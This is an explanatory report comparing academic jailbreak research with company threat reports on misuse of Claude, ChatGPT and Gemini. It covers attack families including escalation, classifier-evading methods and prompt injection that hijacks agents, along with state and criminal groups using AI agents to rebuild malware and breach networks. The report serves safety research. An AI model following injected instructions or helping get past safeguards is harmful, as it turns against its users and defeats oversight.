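# What observed misuse reports reveal about priorities for AI safeguard research

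## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

In a typical test of an AI model's safety limits, testers disguise a request the model should refuse, such as one for instructions for making a weapon, and record whether the model answers. People who use AI to do harm often don't make such requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud in which AI personas posed as human matches on a network of dating apps, and no single exchange with the model revealed the deception.

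Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer written requests, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. All three companies try to stop people from using these systems for crime, espionage or weapons work. Evidence of how well they succeed comes from two groups. Academic researchers attack the models under controlled conditions, while company investigators, police, courts and child-protection hotlines see actual misuse, usually late and incompletely. Better test results should mean fewer victims if the researchers' attacks resemble what offenders do. Otherwise, a model could pass every published test and remain about as useful to a fraudster as before.

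### Basic terms

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to cause harm or break the law. This excludes faults of the system itself, such as a model that invents a drug dose. Companies ban accounts for breaking company rules, which cover more than crime, so a count of their cases is not a count of crimes. Some of Anthropic's 2026 cases involve working scientists whose research on viruses and toxins could serve medicine or weapons (known as dual use), and the company does not assert that they meant harm. Other cases involve rival AI developers who collected Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models.

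A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit misuse, from a model's trained refusals to account bans and identity checks. A jailbreak is an input designed to get help that the model was trained to refuse or a filter was set to block. For example, the user might wrap the request in a story or give the model a character to play. Jailbreaks are a central topic in research on adversarial robustness, meaning how well a model or filter keeps working when someone designs inputs to make it fail. But people need a jailbreak only when a direct request would be refused or blocked, so someone whose request looks innocent enough can get help without one.

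The harm pathway is the chain of steps from a person's intent, through access to AI and other tools, to injury or loss. In a recruitment fraud described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the operators posed as hiring managers at real companies to try to get personal information from job seekers, mostly in Eastern Europe. They used Claude to rewrite their clumsy English as a native speaker would write it and to prepare interview questions. Finding the targets, delivering the messages and exploiting the stolen data were separate steps, and Anthropic could not confirm that the scam had worked on anyone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes the same general pattern, in which offenders typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and some use different AI models at different stages. The model's answer is one step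 in such a chain, and a job board or an email provider might be better placed to interrupt it.

Uplift is the extra harm a person can do with an AI system compared with the best alternative available without it. It therefore depends on what alternatives the person has. Polished English from an AI system helps a fraudster who works alone and writes to hundreds of people much more than one who already has a fluent accomplice. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI compared GPT-4 with publicly available non-AI tools and found that it offered hackers only limited, incremental help. Anthropic's investigators consider speed, scale and depth, and try to judge how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without. Even when investigators have every message, these judgements are estimates, because nobody can observe the same person doing the same thing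 without AI.

### The layers of safeguards

Anthropic describes its safeguards work as a series of layers, from writing policy and shaping a model's training to enforcing the rules in real time and looking for new kinds of misuse. Google lists classifiers, protections inside the model and disabling accounts as safeguards for Gemini. Details differ between companies, but requests to commercial models go through the layers in roughly the same order.

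**Account and region checks** come before any request. A customer needs an account and a way to pay, and the company may refuse service to whole countries, as Anthropic does under its Supported Regions Policy. These checks can only test where a connection appears to come from and whose name is on the account, so someone can get past them with a rented server abroad or a false identity.

**Trained refusal** is a model's tendency, instilled by its developer, to decline certain requests. It works best on requests that look bad. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware and a phishing site. It refused less consistently when the user split the work into small web-development jobs across later sessions. Splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless is called decomposition.

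**Classifiers** are separate models that label requests or answers as allowed or forbidden. They can run on what the user types and on what the model produces, before or after the user sees it. A classifier has only the text to work from, not what the reader will do with it, and this matters most in dual-use fields. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers used Claude for work on venoms and toxins, and the biological classifier mostly let them proceed. Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential, while these researchers were studying novel compounds that might become painkillers or poisons. The company concluded that in highly technical areas a classifier alone cannot permit the good uses and prevent the bad ones, and that the company also needs to know who the customer is.

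**Monitoring across sessions**, or stateful monitoring, means judging a user's requests together over time instead of one at a time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) shows why this is useful. A meaningful share of the hostile activity OpenAI finds falls in what it calls a gray zone of tasks that anybody might request, such as translating texts, modifying code or setting up a website. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour. Anthropic has used a tool called Clio and a method of summarising conversations in stages to find such patterns in more text than staff could read. All of this requires the company to keep records for a while, so it is of little use for customers with zero data retention, whose content the provider does not store.

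**Investigation and bans** add human judgement. Anthropic calls its intelligence team a safety net for harms that automated detection misses. Staff can warn a user, suspend the account or close it, depending on what they find. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals (Anthropic, 2025). No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a third-party collection of such disclosures, lists 1.45 million bans and 52,000 appeals for the second half of the year, with 1,700 appeals succeeding. These are counts of accounts, not offenders, and one organisation can hold thousands of accounts. For example, Anthropic attributes 5,380 fraudulent accounts to a single proxy network that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used.

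**Referral to authorities** comes last and is routine for child sexual abuse material. Anthropic compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known images and reports any match to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports. The company also answers data requests from police and governments under the applicable laws. In other areas, it decides case by case what to pass on and to whom.

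One of Anthropic's cases from May 2026 involved most of these layers. A user sought help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, and a classifier blocked every exchange about it. The proposed experiments aimed to alter how the virus spreads and escapes the immune system, and would take place at a military research institute. That combination worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform sent its traffic through American infrastructure and hid the content behind a zero-retention service. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days.

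The classifier worked, the region check didn't, and the bans caused only a short delay. The platform's developer had also built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Claude's uplift therefore has to be measured against another AI system, since that was now the best alternative. The benefit of Claude's refusals depends on how well the competitor's model answered, which can't be determined from Anthropic's own records.

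Most of these layers also depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it outside the developer's view. Its trained refusals may remain until someone trains them away, but the developer cannot close accounts or monitor traffic. In its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the policy institute IISD also reports the concern that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

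### Where the evidence comes from

Academic papers supply the evidence about attacks. Researchers, some of whom work at AI companies, assemble a list of forbidden requests, try an attack on each, and publish an attack success rate, the share of requests that produced an answer judged harmful. Because they wrote or chose the list, they know exactly how many attempts failed. But nobody involved meant to use the answers, so the experiments are a poor guide to who would use them.

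Threat reports are companies' published accounts of misuse that they found on their own services or investigated elsewhere. The investigators have the offender's actual requests, often many weeks of them, but they tend not to know the outcome. When OpenAI caught a Russian-speaking developer working on password-stealing software, it could see him debugging the code but could not verify what he did with it afterwards.

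Abuse hotlines such as NCMEC collect reports about victims and illegal images, including reports from AI companies, so their counts depend partly on how hard those companies look. Court files list defendants and losses, and sometimes an AI company is the plaintiff. Ubergizmo's *Google Gemini AI Exploited In Massive International Cybercrime Scam* (2026), for example, covers Google's suit against Outsider Enterprise, a Chinese network that Google accuses of exploiting Gemini. Accusations in a complaint are one party's account until a court rules on them.

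Incident databases collect cases from many sources, most of them public. One entry in the AI Incident Database consists of Anthropic's first threat report and several news articles about it. A reader who found the case in the database, in the trade press and on Anthropic's site might count one investigation as three separate confirmations. All five kinds of evidence also suffer from selection bias.

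### A short history of company threat reports

The regular company reports are less than three years old. OpenAI published its first on 14 February 2024, when it worked with Microsoft to close the accounts of five state-affiliated hacking groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly looked up public information, translated documents and asked for help with simple code. In May, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) extended the reporting to propaganda. Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that OpenAI had been the first AI lab to publish such reports. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks.

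Google's Threat Intelligence Group released its first analysis of Gemini misuse on 29 January 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025), government-backed groups were mainly using Gemini for common tasks such as reconnaissance, research on software flaws and writing content. Anthropic posted its first report on 23 April 2025, though the title is dated March. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) said it planned to publish such reports regularly, and it issued others in November 2025 and September 2026. Google's reports have become the most frequent, with editions of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) in February, May, September and November 2026.

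The findings changed considerably over that period. As late as October 2025, OpenAI had found no evidence that its models gave hackers new offensive capabilities. A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) described malware in active use that used AI to change its own behaviour while running. By September 2026, in most of the cyber operations that Anthropic chose to describe, AI carried out or coordinated the attack and people picked the targets. Case selection may explain some of the change, since Anthropic says that it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical misuse. Even so, a researcher guided by the reports of early 2024 would have prepared for hackers who wanted help with translation and debugging, and would have faced a rather different problem two years later.

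### The central question

If research money and talent followed the record of harm, where would they go, and should they follow it?

The first half is a factual question, and answering it requires knowing roughly how much harm each misuse pathway causes, which safeguard would have interrupted it, and how much research already goes into that safeguard. Ban totals and jailbreak success rates don't directly measure any of these, since a million closed accounts may belong to a handful of organisations, and a jailbreak that works nine times in ten may never have led to any harm.

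The second half is a question of judgement, made difficult mainly because the worst harms may not be in the record yet. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* gives the experts' view that some risks from general-purpose AI already cause real harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. Anthropic acted on an uncertain risk when it restricted biological research on its recent models. It did so because its tests could no longer rule out that the models would give meaningful help to someone doing dangerous work, not because of any recorded attack.

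A small number of misuse reports is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that a threat is remote or that the safeguards against it work. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, using only the company's weakest models because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked that kind of work. Anthropic judged that the models' help was mainly clerical. The classifiers are a large part of why so little harm was done in this case, but someone who looked only at the harm would see little reason to fund biological classifiers.

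## Which attacks does academic robustness research study?

Most jailbreak papers report some version of the same experiment. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formally describe it as five steps in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a review of the field.

1. Researchers take a fixed list of harmful requests. Xu and colleagues used HarmBench, a public list from early 2024.
2. An attack T turns each request P into a disguised version, P′ = T(P).
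3. The target model M answers the disguised version with a response, R = M(P′).
4. A judge, usually another language model, compares R with the original request P. It returns 1 if the answer does what P asked for and 0 if it doesn't. The judge gets P instead of P′ because the disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition.
5. The attack success rate is the average of these results over all N attempts, (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N.

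An attack that obtains 30 harmful answers in 200 attempts has a success rate of 15%. Software can run the whole test, so the list of harmful requests can be long. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker model used four families of attack to put 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

Government testers use shorter lists of requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese open-weight model, used 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. CAISI wrote each one with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose because many cyber tasks are dual use. This is sensible, since testers can be sure that a refusal is correct only if the request is clearly illegitimate, but it leaves out the everyday tasks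 in OpenAI's gray zone.

### The main families of attack

Developers train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and a cleverly framed request can make these aims conflict. Safety training also covers fewer kinds of text than the general training before it, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without recognising it as one to refuse. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that safety examples are so sparse on some harmful topics that small changes of wording can be enough to avoid a refusal.

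Some attacks search for a string of text that makes a forbidden answer more likely. A program changes the string a little at a time and keeps the changes that help. It often uses the gradient, which measures how much each small change to the input would change the output. Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters. Other versions use the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Xu and colleagues found that one attack of this kind, LLM-Adaptive, succeeded on 95% of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo and on none to o1-mini, a later OpenAI model.

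Another approach uses a second language model to disguise the request. The second model proposes a wording and revises it in response to each refusal. This needs only the access that any customer has. People also design disguises by hand, such as presenting the request as fiction or as a programming exercise, and then use software to fit each request into the template.

Escalation attacks spread the request over a conversation that starts innocently and moves towards the forbidden subject. Xu and colleagues suggest that these attacks work because safety training consists mostly of short, single exchanges. ActorBreaker, an attack of this type, succeeded on 53% of requests to o1-mini, which had resisted LLM-Adaptive completely. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study from the networking company Cisco, tested the same commercial models with single messages and with whole conversations,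 and the models ranked differently on the two tests.

In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. For example, an AI agent reading someone's email may find a message containing instructions meant for the agent and follow them. CAISI calls this agent hijacking. Closing the user's account would not stop the attacker, who may not have an account.

Each family of attacks has a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, goals and resources. The token counts below are averages that Xu and colleagues measured for one attack of each type on Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model. Tokens are the word fragments that models process and providers charge for.

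| Family | What the attacker knows | What the attacker wants | What the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings | The model's parameters, or the probabilities it gives to words | An answer the model would refuse to give | About 444,000 tokens per request |
| Rewriting by another model | Only the model's replies | The same | About 74,000 tokens |
| Hand-designed disguises | Often nothing about the model | The same | As little as 900 tokens, after someone has had the idea |
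| Escalation over several turns | The model's replies so far | The same, in stages | About 82,000 tokens |
| Prompt injection | What the agent is likely to read | An agent that acts against its own user, for example by sending out passwords | Writing the text and placing it where the agent will find it |

Xu and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot retrain the model. This is reasonable for a commercial service but odd for an open-weight model, whose users can train the refusals away. CAISI makes this point about GLM-5.2 and treats its own jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused. Optimised strings are more of a practical threat when they transfer, so that an attacker can develop them on a model he controls and use them on one he doesn't. Prompts that Xu and colleagues built with LLM-Adaptive on one model worked on others about 43% of the time, though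 all the targets were small open-weight models.

### One attempt and many

The success rate is measured per attempt, and an offender can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.02, that chance is just over 50% after 35 attempts and about 87% after 100. A 2% success rate for single attempts is therefore a poor measure of the risk from someone who has time to make many.

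Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the attack always works on two requests out of a hundred and never works on the other 98. The success rate is again 2%, but repeating the attack doesn't help. Real attacks seem to fall somewhere between these cases. Xu and colleagues took twelve harmful questions, generated ten disguised versions of each, and measured how much the outcomes varied. With ReNeLLM, an attack that hides requests inside other tasks, the outcomes varied on all twelve questions, so at least one version of each got through and at least one failed. They rank it as the least stable of the thirteen attacks they tested. That instability is a drawback for a benchmark that others should be able to reproduce, but it would matter little to an offender who can try ten times.

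Account bans reduce the number of attempts (n) but don't change the chance that each one succeeds (p). If a company closes an account after five failed attempts at p = 0.02, the chance of success per account is just under 10%. The offender would then need twenty accounts to get back to an 87% chance of at least one success. That might stop an individual, but the proxy network that Anthropic linked to Moonshot AI had thousands of accounts.

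CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public prompt injection contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once. But each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, and by the same arithmetic, even a success rate of one in 10,000 would give an 85% chance of at least one hijacking. The fact that all 13 models were hijacked is therefore less informative than the large differences in how often it happened, which did not closely match differences in the models' capability.

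### What is wrong with relying on the success rate

Xu and colleagues report that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys judged attacks by success rate alone. They argue that this does not show the resources an attack requires, whether it works a second time or whether it works on other models. Judging by success rate alone can also reward bad defences, because a system that answers everything with safe-looking but useless text gets an excellent score.

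Attack success rates go out of date quickly. When the researchers ran 13 attacks against ten models released between 2023 and 2025, the attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5-Turbo 59.2% of the time on average, compared with 16.8% for o1-mini and 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An old benchmark result therefore probably overstates the danger from a newer model by the same developer. But newer models aren't necessarily safe, since the average for Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, was 61.8%.

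Average success rates are also the wrong summary for a defender. The 23.2% average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet includes 1% for one attack and 79.5% for ReNeLLM, and an offender who knows both will use ReNeLLM. CAISI deals with this by trying 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reporting the most effective one.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge that decides whether it worked. Xu and colleagues compared automated judges with human ones and found that a simple yes-or-no judge shifted the measured rate by 11.66 percentage points, more than the gap between o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Judges tended to make mistakes when an answer opened with an eager phrase or put harmful content in a fictional setting. A panel of several models came within 0.34 points of the human verdict, but it used about 18 times as many tokens as a specialised classifier. Researchers with many answers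 to judge therefore have a reason to use a less accurate method.

Xu and colleagues propose Security Cube, a set of measures that adds stability, transfer and cost to the success rate. This would be an improvement, but the added measures don't assess whether the answer is correct, and fluent but wrong instructions give an offender no uplift.

### How useful are a jailbroken model's answers?

Earlier work found that jailbreaks make models worse at their tasks, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. A model that has to decode a cipher or play an elaborate role might have less capacity left for the task. If the tax were large, successful jailbreaks would matter less than their success rates suggest.

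In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured the jailbreak tax on five configurations and versions of Claude, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. They applied each jailbreak to multiple-choice questions from five science and biology benchmarks, then compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the plain questions. For every jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

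Under the 28 jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6, set to reason at maximum effort, lost only 7.7% (7.1 points). Much of the difference came from ciphers, which 19 of the jailbreaks used and which the stronger models could decode. Accuracy fell more on questions that required reasoning than on questions of recall. The average loss was 21.8% on the benchmark with the most demanding reasoning and 12.0% on the one with the least.

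The most worrying result is for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that leaves the question unchanged and searches for text that gets it past a classifier. The method reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. On a separate set of 25 harmful biology prompts, it evaded Anthropic's deployed classifier 92 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not argue that a model is safe by assuming jailbreaks will make it less capable.

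That conclusion seems right for question answering, but it is less certain for long practical work. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, even on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. Multiple-choice biology questions also differ from a working laboratory procedure.

CAISI found that the best public jailbreak tended to reduce the amount of relevant detail in GLM-5.2's answers to malicious cyber requests. This appears to conflict with the results of Zhu and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Zhu and colleagues used exam questions that the models also answered without a jailbreak, so they measured the loss of ability. CAISI used requests that the model mostly refused, and a jailbroken model that only partly complies may give vague answers even if its abilities are intact.

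### What government testers found in 2025 and 2026

Success rates under public jailbreaks still distinguish weak safeguards from strong ones. In 2025 NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did much better, refusing most malicious cyber requests even under the most effective of the 30 jailbreaks. But it still answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models CAISI tested.

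Testers increasingly report how much effort it takes to break models that resist all the published attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, looks for universal jailbreaks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies defines these as methods that get a user through a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model, as opposed to a single bad answer. By the time of the talk, his team had broken every system it tested. Some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours, a difference Davies attributes mainly to how much work the developer had put into safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of request.

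The trend is not steady. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI needed six hours in 2026 to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version.

Outside government, the research organisation FAR.AI estimates the price of a reliable jailbreak for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this price varies more than a hundredfold across four leading models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, according to OpenAI documentation cited by the security vendor Penligent in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks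 and Agentic Cyber Risk*, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, and OpenAI fixed those the institute reported.

Hours and dollars are better units than percentages for judging a threat because they can be compared with what different attackers would spend. A state agency could easily afford $14,000, but most of the fraudsters in company threat reports would probably look for something cheaper. These figures measure the work of specialists, though, and an amateur might never succeed. They also measure the cost of finding a jailbreak, not of using one that someone else has shared or sold.

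### Do real attackers work this way?

The argument about whether this research matches reality predates chatbots and began with machine-learning classifiers such as spam filters and malware detectors. Researchers fooled these classifiers with inputs computed from gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that actual attackers use simple tactics and that security practitioners had therefore given little priority to the defences researchers proposed. The six authors came from universities and companies, including Meta and Norton.

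"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" reports a search of the AI Incident Database that found no attacks using gradients. The paper also examines data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most of these looked unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small set of the rest by hand, and the project's website provides screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The tricks took little effort and had been familiar for decades.

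Their second case was Facebook's spam detection, in which several layers of rules and models stand between the attacker and the deep-learning component. Few events reach that component, and a spammer has to pass every layer without necessarily learning which one blocked the spam. A typical paper studies an attack on the last model alone, which would leave most of the spammer's problem unsolved.

Researchers tend to measure an attacker's effort by counting queries, the number of times the attacker consults the system. A 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector showed how poorly this measure works. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on knowledge of phishing rather than on algorithms. For a criminal, the third-placed team's attack may well have been better because it was ready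 sooner, even though it took more queries.

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning, 78 of those considered only deep learning, and three gave any cost in dollars. None counted the human effort.

This is good evidence that simple tricks work. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones, which Apruzzese and colleagues admit they cannot prove. Their sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have excluded any page with a computed disguise good enough for the detector to classify it as harmless with high confidence.

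For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They used 43 questions, including who could access the companies' training data, models and model outputs, and compared the answers with what the six most-studied attacks require. All six attacks were possible in some companies, but research was "too generous" to attackers, particularly in the share of training data they could alter and the number of queries they could make.

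The survey's findings apply only partly to today's chatbots. Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and they did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Their respondents mostly described companies' own models, which outsiders often cannot query, whereas anyone with an account can keep querying a commercial chatbot, at least until the provider notices.

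The value of a defence also depends on how much an attack harms the victim. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) modelled a classifier that is right 95% of the time, assuming that 1% of its inputs are attacks, every attack succeeds, and all errors are equally harmful. A version hardened against attacks is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Under these assumptions, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points (0.95 × 0.01), which keeps accuracy above 94.05%. On this basis, and because hardening is expensive, Raff and colleagues advised most companies against it.

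They also point out that a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. If it does a hundred times as much harm, giving up almost 48 percentage points of accuracy is justified under their equation. It can therefore be right to give up accuracy for a bioweapons classifier but not for a spam filter, even if attackers are equally rare.

Defenders of worst-case testing reply that a defence must also hold against attacks that nobody has used yet. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) is the classic demonstration. Nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference had appeared to work, largely because they made standard gradient-based attacks fail, but new techniques got around seven of them. If companies had deployed those defences, criminals could have found the weaknesses first.

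The gradient may also matter less than the objection suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) grants that a real adversary might not compute gradients, but assumes they could try random changes and keep the best. If so, gradients help researchers find more quickly the weaknesses that an attacker could find by trial and error. Critics still object in cases where outsiders can't query the system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that this is normal for software that detects network intrusions, and that expensive protection against gradient attacks has little benefit there.

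Much of the original complaint no longer applies to language models. Most of the jailbreaks that Xu and colleagues catalogue need only the public interface, and some cost less than a cent to run. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

The mismatch is now between the openly malicious requests in tests and the innocent-looking ones that offenders often make. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests. CAISI also gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to build working attacks on known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The model refused none of these tasks, which were not framed as overtly malicious.

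## What misuse do AI companies report?

Most company reports describe a few operations in detail without indicating how common each type is. Cyberattacks are the main exception. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic employees, analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

### Cyberattacks

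The three investigators coded the accounts with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. It lists techniques for achieving 14 aims, called tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing data. For each account, the team summarized what the user did with Claude, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched them to catalogue entries. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

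The most common use was malware development: 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) used Claude for it. Almost as many (64.7%) got help disguising files or code, and a little over half got help disabling security software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, spreading from one machine to others inside a network the attacker is already in. So most of these people used AI to prepare attacks and did much less with it once they were inside.

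The sample isn't random, because Guru and colleagues included only the accounts banned by Anthropic that had enough detail to code. This probably left out people who asked only two or three questions before they were banned. The median account in the sample used Claude for 16 different techniques, but the typical offender may well use it for fewer.

The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such components, so a single zero makes the total zero. Under that rule, someone who had written working malware with obvious intent would score zero until investigators found a victim. Adding the components avoids this, but the result measures how worried a defender should be and doesn't predict whether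 an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. The mix of techniques is perhaps better evidence of a real change, because it depends less on judgements about potential impact. The most common techniques stayed much the same, but tool development became 12% less frequent and phishing 8.6%. Looking up the user accounts on a target's systems became 8.9% more frequent, and automated data theft 6.2%. Attackers usually do both after they have broken in.

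Users' technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score (0.28), and the number of techniques they used correlated only weakly with the whole score (0.27). The highest possible score, 100, went to an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Its operators used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. They stood out because they had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary security-testing tools and let it decide on and carry out many of the steps itself. ATT&CK has no entry for this, so counting techniques would not have identified the highest-risk user in the sample.

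Anthropic's September 2026 report gives much fuller accounts of individual operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic labels each actor with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", and a number.

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation, and Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reporting that links the actor to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were especially interested in military drones. They used AI at every stage, from listing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also monitored whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

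Attackers used to have to build new malware each time defenders learned to recognise the old version. If AI does the rebuilding, this takes attackers almost no effort, though Anthropic says only that capable attackers could in theory outpace defenders this way. GTG-20006 changed its malware before delivering it, whereas the malware that Google found in November 2025 changed itself while running.

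The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. It also tampered with hotel wifi to reach guests connected with Ukraine. Microsoft published its own description of the wifi method in July 2026, so that part of the account doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

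The people behind GTG-50014 wanted money, and Anthropic suspects that they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless the companies pay. One of them, a French speaker, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for access keys that developers had left inside. This search and a second automated one gave that person access in most of the breaches that Anthropic confirmed for them.

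Another affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. These tokens let a computer stay signed in without a password. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In a different breach, the attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

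The victims included a technology provider that lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, and an airline whose systems held records on tens of millions of passengers. These numbers measure exposure, not how many passengers or cardholders suffered losses.

Criminals were looking for carelessly stored keys long before AI, but these operators often didn't understand the systems they had entered. They gave the AI a general goal, such as finding customer data, and it worked out how that company stored the data. Obscure or unusual systems used to give companies some protection because intruders needed time to learn them. Anthropic thinks this protection has gone.

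GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha. At least two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. They targeted roughly fifty organisations. They took students' personal data from an education-technology company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. However, all their hands-on break-ins were at organisations in China.

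The group's main project was a continuous search for unknown software flaws. AI agents examined the code of security products and network devices, suggested where a flaw might be, wrote programs to exploit it and tested them on the group's own copies. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a single month. The group also confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product in its own lab. Companies can't patch flaws they don't know about, so this problem differs from the ShinyHunters breaches, which involved exposed keys that companies can remove.

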